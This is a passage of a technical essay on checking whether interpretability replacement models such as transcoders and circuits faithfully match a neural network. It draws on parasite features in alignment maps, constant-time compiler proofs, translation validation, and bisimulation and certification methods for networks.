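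Geiger and colleagues expect many readers to deny that this circuit really uses the two-step algorithm, and they attribute this to what people want from explanations. We see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do next. Suppose a child can solve the pairs task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. An explanation supports such predictions only if its variables correspond to something the system uses on new inputs. A compiler verifier doesn't need this correspondence, because it uses the relation only to construct a proof.

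They therefore recommend restricting the map and testing whether the match extends to new cases. Linear maps are a plausible restriction, since a later layer can easily read out whatever a linear map finds. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. The failure of the non-linear maps on new names also supports restricting the map. They expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

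### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They start with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. At some layer, a direction in the model's state determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add one neuron that is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every text.

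Now consider an absurd rule on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). A linear map can make the model seem to follow it under intervention. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map always changes the state in the same way,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction the swap reads and $w$ the direction it writes. The only constraint is $r\cdot w = 1$.

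Let $(g, n)$ be the gender neuron and the position along the number direction, and suppose that the model picks a plural verb when $n$ is positive. "The man" gives $(-1,-1)$ and "the woman" gives $(1,-1)$. We choose $r = (1,0)$, which reads only gender, and $w = (1,1)$, which also writes to number. Swapping the woman's value into the man's run gives

$$(-1,-1) + 2\,(1,1) = (1,1),$$

so the model now continues "the man" with a plural verb. Swapping between two masculine subjects changes nothing. Gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

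Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which joins a direction that only detects a property to another that only steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if a model has two such directions that aren't parallel and the states with and without the property form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but it needs a wider separation between the groups, because rotations have to read and write along the same direction and so can't amplify a small difference.

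Even without added neurons, real models have directions that happen to separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues exploited these with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this steered the verb by the subject's gender more strongly than rotations alone. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best intervention multiplied the odds of the verb form that the absurd rule requires by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone did as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by about 12, so allowing only rotations isn't a reliable safeguard.

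The gender rule is easy to reject, because the model still produces "the woman is" when it runs without intervention. Addition is a more worrying case. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it computes a "carry" variable, which is 1 when the last digits sum to more than 9. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible maps seemed to find one, especially in layer 20.

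Three results suggest that it is a parasite. First, the direction that separates problems with a carry from those without is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. For ordinary number agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the two directions can coincide. Second, removing both dimensions from the model's state lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. There may be a small effect, but the model hardly needs these dimensions to add. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Third, and most tellingly, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy in each case, even though a carry that changes the sum by 7, for example, makes no sense in addition.

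None of this shows that Llama lacks a carry variable. It may represent one in a way that these maps can't find.

Parasites can also pass a test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, the map still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37. New words of the same kind are a mild test, and a map that joins two real directions in the model can pass it. The reply from Geiger and colleagues therefore works better against arbitrary maps than against parasites.

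### What this means for transcoders

The theorem about unrestricted maps is a weak objection to per-layer transcoders, because researchers can't choose the map at layer boundaries. If a layer and its transcoder respond differently to an intervention there, no choice of map can hide the difference, so a match is evidence that the two compute alike.

Researchers regain some freedom in how they explain the model when they interpret the features. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand under labels such as "say a sport", and the best grouping depends on the analysis. The published explanation therefore involves a second translation, from features to concepts. This translation is far more constrained than an arbitrary function, but someone who tries enough groupings may still find one that fits a mistaken account.

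Parasites are a more relevant concern because a transcoder feature, like a parasite, reads one direction and writes another. Training could in principle connect two directions that the original model keeps separate. Sutter and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders might do something similar, but their experiments cover only alignment maps.

Training rules out the crudest cases. A feature that read gender and wrote "plural" would write "plural" after every feminine subject. The MLP layer doesn't, so the reconstruction error would rise. But training can't separate properties that always occur together in the training text. Suppose a layer takes two non-negative inputs and returns $x_2$, and in every training example $x_1 = x_2$. A transcoder with the single feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ has no error on the training data. If we set the inputs to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the layer returns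 0 and the transcoder returns 1.

Perturbing one feature at a time could miss this mistake. If we add the feature's output to the original model, later layers respond as the circuit predicts, because they use that output. If we perturb an earlier feature that writes to $x_1$, our feature's activation also changes as predicted, because we calculate it by reading $x_1$ from the original's state. Both tests pass, even though changing $x_1$ in the original never affects the layer's output.

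For features with a direct connection, part of the correlation of 0.72 may therefore be automatic. Comparing whole responses is a better test because it includes what the original model's MLP layers do after the change. It would show the transcoder's output rising while the layer's output stayed the same. If someone could find a prompt on which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, that would also reveal the mistake, without any intervention.

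## Proofs that preserve how a program runs

Interventions compare two computations by changing them partway through. We can also record how each one runs without changing it, then compare the records. Compiler researchers have developed ways to prove properties of such records, because a cryptographic program can compute the right answer in a way that reveals a secret key.

### Correct code that leaks secrets

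A program's running time can depend on the data it handles. The encryption method RSA raises a number to a secret power, and a common algorithm goes through the bits of that power one by one, doing an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. Anyone who can time each round can work out the key. Memory use can also leak information, because processors keep recently used data in a fast cache. An attacker whose program shares the cache can often work out which addresses another program has used.

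Cryptographers therefore follow a discipline called constant-time programming: neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses may depend on secrets. (Despite the name, the rule doesn't mention time.) Suppose a program should set $x$ to $y$ if a secret bit $b$ is 1, and leave $x$ alone otherwise. To avoid a branch, the programmer can write

$$\text{mask} = -b, \qquad x = (y \text{ AND mask}) \text{ OR } (x \text{ AND NOT mask}).$$

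If $b$ is 1, the mask is all ones and the formula selects $y$. If $b$ is 0, the mask is all zeros and the formula selects $x$.

Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte report in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* that version 5.0 of clang, a widely used C compiler, undid this precaution. With certain settings for 32-bit processors, it translated the formula into the equivalent of "if $b$, set $x$ to $y$".

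*Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (2018), a talk by the same three researchers, adds an example with memory addresses. The cipher rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, returning to "a" after "z". The source program does this with arithmetic, but a compiler could instead store all 26 answers in a table and look up the right one. If the letter is secret, the address now reveals it, since encoding "c" reads entry 2 of the table and encoding "t" reads entry 19.

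Both translations are correct because they return the right answer for every input. Both would pass an ordinary simulation proof, which compares the values of variables and the program's visible behaviour but not its branches or addresses.

Newer compilers still cause such leaks. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) found that version 18 of LLVM, the software on which clang is built, introduced leaks into RSA and digital-signature code that version 12 had compiled without them. They found no leak in selection code compiled for 64-bit processors, where the compiler can use an instruction that selects a value without branching. They traced most of the leaks they studied to a small set of optimisations, which programmers can switch off with little loss of speed.

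### Comparing two runs

To prove that a compiler doesn't introduce leaks, Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte first add a trace to each step of a program. The trace records the outcome of a branch or the address of a memory access, and it is empty for many steps. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same trace, even if their secret inputs differ, so this can't be checked by looking at a single run.

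The simplest way to preserve the property would be to require the compiled program to have exactly the same trace as the source program, but this would forbid most optimisations. For example, a compiler can simplify $0 \times t[i]$ to 0, which removes a memory access, without revealing a secret. It also reveals no secret when it runs out of registers and adds memory accesses to keep some values on the stack, an area of memory for temporary data.

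Barthe and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which requires that if two runs of the source program have equal traces, the two corresponding runs of the compiled program do too. The table applies this test to four changes that a compiler might make.

| Change | Two runs | Source traces | Compiled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection becomes a branch | $b = 1$ and $b = 0$ | empty, empty | true, false |
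| rot13 becomes a table | "c" and "t" | empty, empty | entry 2, entry 19 |
| $0 \times t[i]$ becomes 0 | $i = 3$ in both | entry 3, entry 3 | empty, empty |
| A secret moves to the stack | two different secrets | empty, empty | slot 8, slot 8 |

The selection and rot13 changes fail because equal source traces lead to different compiled traces. The other two pass even though the compiled trace differs from the source trace.

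The proof again works one step at a time, but each step now involves eight states. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the states of the two source runs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the states of the matching compiled runs. Each run takes a step:

$$s_1 \xrightarrow{\,t\,} s_1', \qquad s_2 \xrightarrow{\,t\,} s_2', \qquad c_1 \xrightarrow{\,\tau_1\,} c_1', \qquad c_2 \xrightarrow{\,\tau_2\,} c_2'.$$

The two source steps have the same trace $t$, and the proof must show that $\tau_1 = \tau_2$. It may assume that the two source runs are at the same point in the source program and that the two compiled runs are at the same point in the compiled program. It must also show that this is still true after the step, so that the induction can continue.

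These eight states form the corners of a cube. Two opposite faces are ordinary simulation squares, each relating a source run to its compiled run. If somebody has already proved the compiler correct, the new proof can assume those squares instead of showing again that the compiled program computes the right values. Barthe and colleagues say that proving constant-time preservation is generally easier than proving correctness.

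When one source step becomes several compiled steps, the proof must also show that both runs take the same number of compiled steps.

### A realistic compiler

Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) applied the method to CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. They first had to change the compiler because it sometimes added branches, for example when converting certain whole numbers to floating-point numbers. They then proved that 17 of its 20 passes preserve the constant-time property.

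Most passes didn't need a direct proof with the cube. Six leave the trace unchanged, and five only delete entries. Two rearrange memory, which replaces old addresses with new ones, and three make other changes that can be predicted without knowing the secrets. The remaining pass puts the instructions into a sequence. It may turn "if $c$ then A else B" into "if not $c$ then B else A", so the compiled trace has "false" where the source trace has "true". The source trace still determines the compiled one, but the researchers had to use the cube to prove this, and they describe the experience as "not especially pleasant".

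The new proofs made the development 14% larger and took about half a person-year. A set of cryptographic programs ran 1.45% slower on average when compiled with the modified compiler than with the original. The result doesn't cover C's unspecified order of evaluation, and two other passes remain unproved. The modified compiler also no longer accepts some features of C, such as "switch" statements.

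### Wider versions of the method

Three papers from 2025 extend the approach. One concerns speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the outcome of a branch and continues before the outcome has been computed. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the cache still shows which addresses the discarded work used. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) include this discarded work in the trace and let the attacker choose the guesses. They found that the compiler GCC can delete a standard protection because the protection has no effect when every guess is right. They also proved that nine passes, modelled on those of a compiler for cryptographic code, preserve the stronger property.

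Another difficulty is that a source language may leave some choices open. For example, it may not specify where in memory a temporary array goes, so even two runs on the same input can have different traces. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, handle such cases by describing traces with functions instead of comparing pairs of runs. In the simplest version of their condition for compilers, every source program has a fixed function $\gamma$ such that

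$$\text{compiled trace} = \gamma(\text{source trace}).$$

For deterministic programs, this is equivalent to the condition on pairs. If equal source traces always lead to equal compiled traces, $\gamma$ can map each source trace to its single compiled trace. Choices that the compiler resolves, such as the array's address, need a stronger condition. Conoly and colleagues proved two such conditions for an existing compiler without changing it.

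The cube requires both runs to stay at the same point in the program, which rules out any branch on a secret, even one whose two sides leave the same trace. *Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation* (Rosemann, Hack and Garg, 2025) removes this restriction and extends simulation proofs to properties that involve any number of runs.

They also show that whether an optimisation is safe can depend on what the trace records. Suppose a program branches on a secret, and each side writes 1 and then 2 to a public variable. The compiler deletes a redundant write from each side, leaving only the write of 2 on one side and only the write of 1 on the other. If the trace includes the values, the compiled program reveals the secret. If the trace shows only which variable the program wrote to, both sides still look the same, and the optimisation is safe.

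### A trace condition for networks

Nobody seems to have applied this kind of condition to replacement models, so what follows is a new and untested sketch. Let $O_\ell(x)$ be a trace of how the original computes layer $\ell$'s output on input $x$, and let $R_\ell(x)$ be the same for the replacement. The condition is that every layer has a fixed function $\gamma_\ell$ such that

$$R_\ell(x) = \gamma_\ell(O_\ell(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

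If two inputs produce identical traces at some layer of the original, their traces at that layer of the replacement must also be identical to each other. The replacement can still use different parts.

The trace could record which units are active or only how many. It could also record the values the layer reads from the residual stream. For a CLT, these values would have to include those read by earlier features that write to the layer. Here are the results for three replacements from earlier sections.

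| Replacement | Which units are active | How many units are active | Values read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising feature | caught | caught | missed |
| Skipped XOR step | missed | missed | caught |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ for the absolute value | missed | caught | missed |

The memorising feature comes from the simplified version of the experiment by Olah. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) activate the same three neurons in the original layer. The memorising feature is active on (1, 1, 1) but not on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the original's trace can't determine the replacement's. Recording the values each layer reads doesn't help, because the original layer reads the whole input, which determines everything that happens afterwards.

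In that case, comparing the outputs would also reveal the mistake. But a trace of active units can detect differences that don't affect the outputs. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-5) - 5$ computes the absolute value exactly with three neurons. The original layer has the same active neuron at 3 and at 7, but the replacement switches from $\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$, so it fails the condition.

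One replacement for the XOR network copies the neurons e, f, g and h and adds four shortcut features. On all 16 possible inputs, each shortcut feature is active exactly when both neurons in a particular pair are active. The original's active units therefore determine the replacement's, so checking for this relationship doesn't reveal that the replacement skips a step.

The difference does show up in the values read. The original's second layer reads e = 0, f = 0, g = 1 and h = 0 for both the input 1, 1, 1, −1 and the input −1, −1, 1, −1. In the replacement, the features that produce the second layer's output read a and b, which differ between the two inputs. But this result depends on what the trace records. If it recorded only a − b, which is 0 for both inputs, the replacement would pass on all 16 inputs.

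Listing which places in the stream each layer reads, without their values, also wouldn't be enough. The original's list for the second layer is always e, f, g, h, and the replacement's is always a, b, c, d. Since neither list ever changes, a function that always returns "a, b, c, d" satisfies the condition. We would have to require the lists to be identical for them to catch the skipped step.

For the two forms of the absolute value, knowing which of the original's two neurons is active is enough to predict whether the replacement's single unit is active. Knowing only how many are active is not enough, because the original has one active neuron at both 1 and −1, while the replacement's unit is active at 1 but not at −1.

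The alarm layers A and B pass when the trace records which units are active. Each unit in B is active when its counterpart in A is inactive, except exactly at the threshold, much like the reversed branches in CompCert. Distinguishing a detector for "too hot" from a detector for "not too hot" would require a stricter condition.

### What a pass would be worth

Cryptographers worry only about a compiled program that reveals more than its source, so they require only that the source's trace determine the compiled program's. A replacement whose features were never active would pass, because its trace would always be empty. For an explanation, we would also want the replacement's trace to determine the original's. The replacement that skips the XOR step fails this reverse condition even if the trace records only which units are active, because it never has active units in the second layer, while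 the original's neuron i is active on some inputs and not on others. But a CLT that correctly merges two layers into one would also fail.

Two programs can use different methods even when each one's trace determines the other's. For example, insertion sort can use a linear scan or a binary search to find where a new number belongs in the sorted section. If the trace records the outcome of every comparison and all the numbers are different, the linear scan's trace determines the new number's position, which in turn determines the outcome of every comparison in the binary search. The same reasoning works in reverse, so each trace determines the other, although binary search can need far fewer comparisons.

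A more practical problem is that the condition constrains the replacement only when two inputs give the original the same trace. Cryptographic programmers write code to have the same trace for every secret, which provides plenty of pairs to compare. In a network, 30 neurons that switch on and off independently have more than a billion possible patterns, and an MLP layer has thousands of neurons. If almost every token in a test set produced its own pattern, almost no pairs would be left to compare, and nearly any replacement would pass. The function $\gamma_\ell$ could then be a huge lookup table, which would be as uninformative as an unrestricted alignment map.

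Compiler proofs avoid this problem because researchers work out $\gamma$ from the compiler's translation rules. Conoly and colleagues construct it by following the source program step by step, using the trace to decide which way each branch goes. A trained transcoder has no such rules. Researchers could record less so that traces repeat more often, for example by comparing one feature with only the few neurons it seems to represent, but the result would then depend on which neurons they chose.

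## Checking the correspondence for a particular network

CompCert's proof covers every program it might compile. Nobody could prove something similar about transcoder training, which is a long numerical search with no guarantee about the result. When compiler researchers can't verify a compiler, they can use translation validation, which means checking each compiled program against its source instead of proving that the compiler is always right.

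A separate program, the validator, does the checking. It takes a source program $P$ and a compiled program $C$ and returns true or false. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so no validator can recognise every correct translation. It has to return false whenever it can't establish the match, even if the translation happens to be right. Leroy calls a validator verified if somebody has proved that

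$$\forall P, C:\quad \mathrm{Validate}(P,C) = \text{true} \implies P \approx C,$$

where $P \approx C$ stands for whichever kind of preserved behaviour we want. With a verified validator, we can turn an untrusted compiler $\mathrm{Comp}$ into a trustworthy one:

$$\mathrm{Comp}'(P) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \mathrm{Comp}(P) = C \text{ and } \mathrm{Validate}(P,C) = \text{true},\\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

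$\mathrm{Comp}'$ never returns a wrong program, however faulty $\mathrm{Comp}$ is, but it may return errors too often to be useful. Leroy recommends this approach when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

Validation is easier if the compiler supplies the simulation relation, which *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) calls a witness. Suppose a program sets $y = 42$, then $z = y - 41$, then $x = x \times (z-1)$, and the compiler simplifies the last two instructions to $z = 1$ and $x = 0$. The witness records that the variables agree in both programs at each point, that $y$ is 42 after the first instruction, and that $z$ is 1 after the second. An automatic solver can check each step from these facts. Nobody has to verify the compiler or the code that writes the witness, because a wrong witness fails the check. This makes the method practical for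 compilers such as GCC, which have millions of lines of code. The paper also extends the method to security properties, including trace conditions like those for constant-time code.

We can treat a trained replacement the same way, with the original model as the source, training as the untrusted compiler, and equality of the two residual streams as the proposed relation. We still have to decide what $\approx$ should mean, and existing checks for networks differ on this. Most cover only outputs, some cover the state at each layer, and very few cover the parts.

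### Checks on sampled inputs

The cheapest check is to run both models on random inputs and count the violations. If the inputs are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and Palumbo and colleagues use a standard method called Clopper–Pearson to turn it into limits on the true violation rate. Suppose there are no violations in 10,000 samples. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

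$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.00037,$$

or about 0.037%. A perfect score therefore never gives a limit of zero.

The limit holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. To bring it down to one in a billion, the frequency of the password in the earlier example, we would need about 3.7 billion samples without a violation. The samples also need to be independent, so 10,000 tokens from ten documents are much weaker evidence than one token from each of 10,000 documents. A pass covers only what the test compares. Of the four axioms that Palumbo and colleagues test this way, the two on equivalence concern layer states and the two on replaceability concern outputs.

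In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) produced certificates for much larger models. For each layer of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, a file records how far a substitute's output was from the layer's on a set of prompts, and anyone can recompute the figures. To pass, a layer typically needs an error of at most 0.01 on 94% of tokens and must meet a similar test on the model's loss. The harder set of prompts contains only 251 tokens. Even if these were independent random draws, a perfect score would rule out only violation rates above about 1.5%.

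Andric's substitutes are also copies of the original layers, with the same weights, so any errors come from numerical differences between two pieces of software. The worst-case bound is still too loose to be useful. Andric used the proof checker Lean to prove that errors combine as in the earlier recurrence, and estimated stretch factors of 160,000 to 600,000 for five of the 22 layers. If every layer had the smallest of these factors, the bound would allow an error of 0.002 in the first layer to grow to more than $10^{100}$ by the last, but the largest error Andric measured was about 2.1.

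A copy will pass almost any comparison, so we learn little when it passes. McCann acknowledges a similar problem in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026). McCann set four pass marks in advance for an explanation of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, but built the explanation from the model's own weights. The weight comparison therefore passed automatically. So did two intervention tests, because the prediction was mathematically identical to the measurement. Only the output comparison could have failed, and it did, with a discrepancy 1.74 times the allowed amount.

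### Bounds for every input in a region

A checker can cover infinitely many inputs by computing with sets of values instead of single numbers. Suppose the temperature given to the alarm layers A and B from earlier is anywhere from −1 to 3. In A, the "too cold" neuron is then between 0 and 1 and the "too hot" neuron between 0 and 2, so the alarm is between 0 and 3. The same calculation for B gives −1 to 4. Judging from these ranges alone, the two alarms could differ by as much as 4.

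In fact the two layers always give the same output. We can prove this by splitting the temperatures at 0 and 1, where neurons switch on or off, because both layers reduce to the same linear formula on each of the three pieces. Splitting gives an exact answer but may require a great many pieces, so it can take much more compute than calculating ranges, which gives only loose bounds.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, use such methods to compare a network with a compressed version. They merge the two into one network that takes a shared input and returns the difference between the outputs. They then compute a set that contains everything the merged network can return, called its reachable set. The largest vector in that set gives a bound

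$$\|\Phi_L(x) - \Phi_S(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the region},$$

where $\Phi_L$ is the large network and $\Phi_S$ the small one. Xiang and Shao call the networks approximately bisimilar with precision $\varepsilon$. A bisimulation is a simulation that works in both directions, but their version relates only the final outputs.

They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which they compressed to two layers of ten. To show that an original is safe, they checked that the small network's outputs stay more than $\varepsilon$ away from the forbidden ones. This worked for 18 of 27 networks. The other nine were marked "uncertain", and separate checks of the originals found that three were unsafe and six were safe. The gaps for those six ranged from 0.037 to 0.18, while every confirmed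 network had a gap below 0.026. The method can therefore fail to confirm a safe network, just as a validator can reject a correct translation.

One safety check took 0.26 seconds on the small network and 504 seconds on the original. These times appear to exclude the calculation of $\varepsilon$, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the original. Calculating $\varepsilon$ is easier to justify if someone wants to check many properties.

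Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this kind of equivalence checking to circuits. Their circuits are subsets of an image network's own neurons or filters, with the rest set to zero. They use an automatic verifier to check whether the circuit and the full network, given the same input, can ever differ in output by more than a set tolerance. The check covers inputs in small neighbourhoods around three images. Starting from the full network, they try removing one component at a time and keep each removal that passes this check.

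For comparison, they built circuits the usual way, by testing sampled inputs, and then gave these circuits the full check.

| Images | Components in network | Average circuit size, sampled | Average circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that pass the full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
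| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The last column shows that agreement on samples can break down very close to them. It doesn't measure how often sampled circuits go wrong, because one bad point in a region is enough to fail a circuit. The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding one for the small photographs took about 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling.

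A stricter check lets the removed components take any values they could have on inputs in the region, instead of holding them at zero. It requires proof that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance throughout the region under every such intervention. When Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits without a verifier, between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found passed this check.

Both certificates cover outputs, and more than one circuit can qualify for them. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that combines six components by XOR: $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. The repeated components cancel, so the network returns $x_2$. A circuit with only the first component also returns $x_2$, and so does a circuit that combines $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Removing any component from either circuit would make it give wrong answers. A researcher could prove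 that either circuit matches the network on every input, even though the two describe different calculations.

### Proofs built from an explanation

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof of its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the about 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation.

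*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. As with a compiler's witness, a bad explanation can't make the result false, but it does weaken the bound.

The explanation here is that the network attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. These are three of the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried:

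| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst about them | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first. It works because, in this kind of network, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee a correct answer on the full input. The third proof relies on more of the explanation and loses much more accuracy.

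Some shorter proofs established almost nothing. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with one dominant pattern and some apparent noise. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, which gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They call this problem compounding structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

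The certificate covers accuracy, which depends only on the network's outputs. Running every input gives the best bound without any understanding of the network, so a good bound alone is not evidence for an explanation. Gross and colleagues therefore compare proofs of similar length. Among these, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention fitted the simplified description better. This is reasonable evidence that the description captures something real, though a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

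People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such a proof from a crosscoder, which describes many layers with one set of features. The proof bounds the distance between the true and reconstructed states at every layer, so in principle it covers layer states. It uses the same recurrence as before.

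Each layer adds error partly because features interact inside neurons. Suppose one feature contributes −1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes 2. Treated separately, they produce outputs of 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Together they give the neuron an input of 1, so the true output is 1. The paper measures these interactions in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not yet for the whole model.

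### Matching neurons exactly

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, defines a bisimulation on the neurons themselves. We divide each layer's neurons into groups. Two neurons may share a group only if they have the same activation function, the same added constant, and the same total incoming weight from every group in the previous layer. Prabhakar calls that total the pre-sum:

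$$\mathrm{PreSum}(S, s') = \sum_{s\in S} W(s,s').$$

Take a network with one input and three neurons,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 3b).$$

Neurons $a$ and $b$ can form a group, and the pre-sum from that group to $c$ is $1 + 3 = 4$. The merged network has one neuron for each group and uses the pre-sums as weights:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(4m).$$

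If $x = 5$, then $a$, $b$ and $m$ are all 5, and $c$ and $c'$ are both 20. If the network also had a neuron $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 2b)$, $d$ could join $c$'s group, because its pre-sum is also 4.

Let $N_i$ be the first $i$ layers of the original and $M_i$ those of the merged network, and let $\alpha$ convert a state by keeping one value per group. Prabhakar proves that, provided any grouped inputs have equal values,

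$$\alpha(N_i(x)) = M_i(\alpha(x))$$

at every layer. The proof is an induction like Leroy's. If the neurons in each group have equal values at one layer, only the total weight from each group matters, so grouped neurons also have equal values at the next.

This is the strongest of the certificates described here. It covers outputs, layer states and the role of each group of neurons on every input, but it doesn't cover interventions that separate the members of a group. If we set $a$ to 0 and leave $b$ at 5, then $c$ is 15, and the merged network has no matching state because $m$ can't be both 0 and 5.

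Prabhakar's method shrinks a single network, but we could try it on a layer and its replacement by placing them side by side and looking for groups that contain neurons from both. Alarm layers A and B would fail this check because no neuron in A has the same weight and constant as a neuron in B. That would be the right result for anyone who wants to know whether the layers have matching parts, even though their outputs always agree.

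Checking a proposed grouping takes time proportional to the number of connections. The main difficulty is that trained networks seldom contain neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also allows the constants and pre-sums to differ by up to $\delta$. The error bound then grows at each layer by a factor of twice the width times the largest weight. With 50 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, the factor is 50.

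### The distance to language models

The guarantees become stronger as the networks become smaller.

| Check | Covers | On which inputs | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded errors (Andric) | Layer states | A few prompts | 1.1 billion parameters, plus three layers of a larger model |
| Certified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Outputs | Neighbourhoods of three images | 72 filters, over 200,000 weights |
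| Merged difference network (Xiang and Shao) | Outputs | A whole region | 300 hidden neurons, about 13,000 weights |
| Compact proof (Gross and colleagues) | Accuracy | All | One attention layer, about 8,000 weights |
| Exact bisimulation (Prabhakar) | Outputs, states and groups of neurons | All | A worked example with six hidden neurons |

The amount of computation grows for a different reason in each method. Exact analysis of a region may have to consider every combination of active and inactive neurons, and 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations, although most can't occur in a small region. Hadad and colleagues' method calls the verifier once for each component, averaging roughly 40 seconds a call for the network with 72 filters. Running every input is impossible even for very short prompts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{20}$ prompts of four tokens.

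A transcoder with 163,840 features would have over 300 million weights even if the residual stream had only 1,000 coordinates. Even if a verifier could handle a transcoder that large, it would usually reject the claim that the transcoder nearly equals the original, and correctly, because transcoders already have sizeable errors on their training text.

Narrower claims are more promising. Suppose a researcher believes that one transcoder feature reproduces the combined output of three ReLU neurons. The neurons' outputs depend on only three numbers from the residual stream, one for each neuron's input direction, and the feature's output depends on a fourth. A verifier could compare the feature's output with the neurons' combined output over every allowed combination of those four numbers, which is a far smaller problem than any in the table except Prabhakar's. If the two outputs differed by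 more than the tolerance, an exact verifier could also return a combination for which they do.
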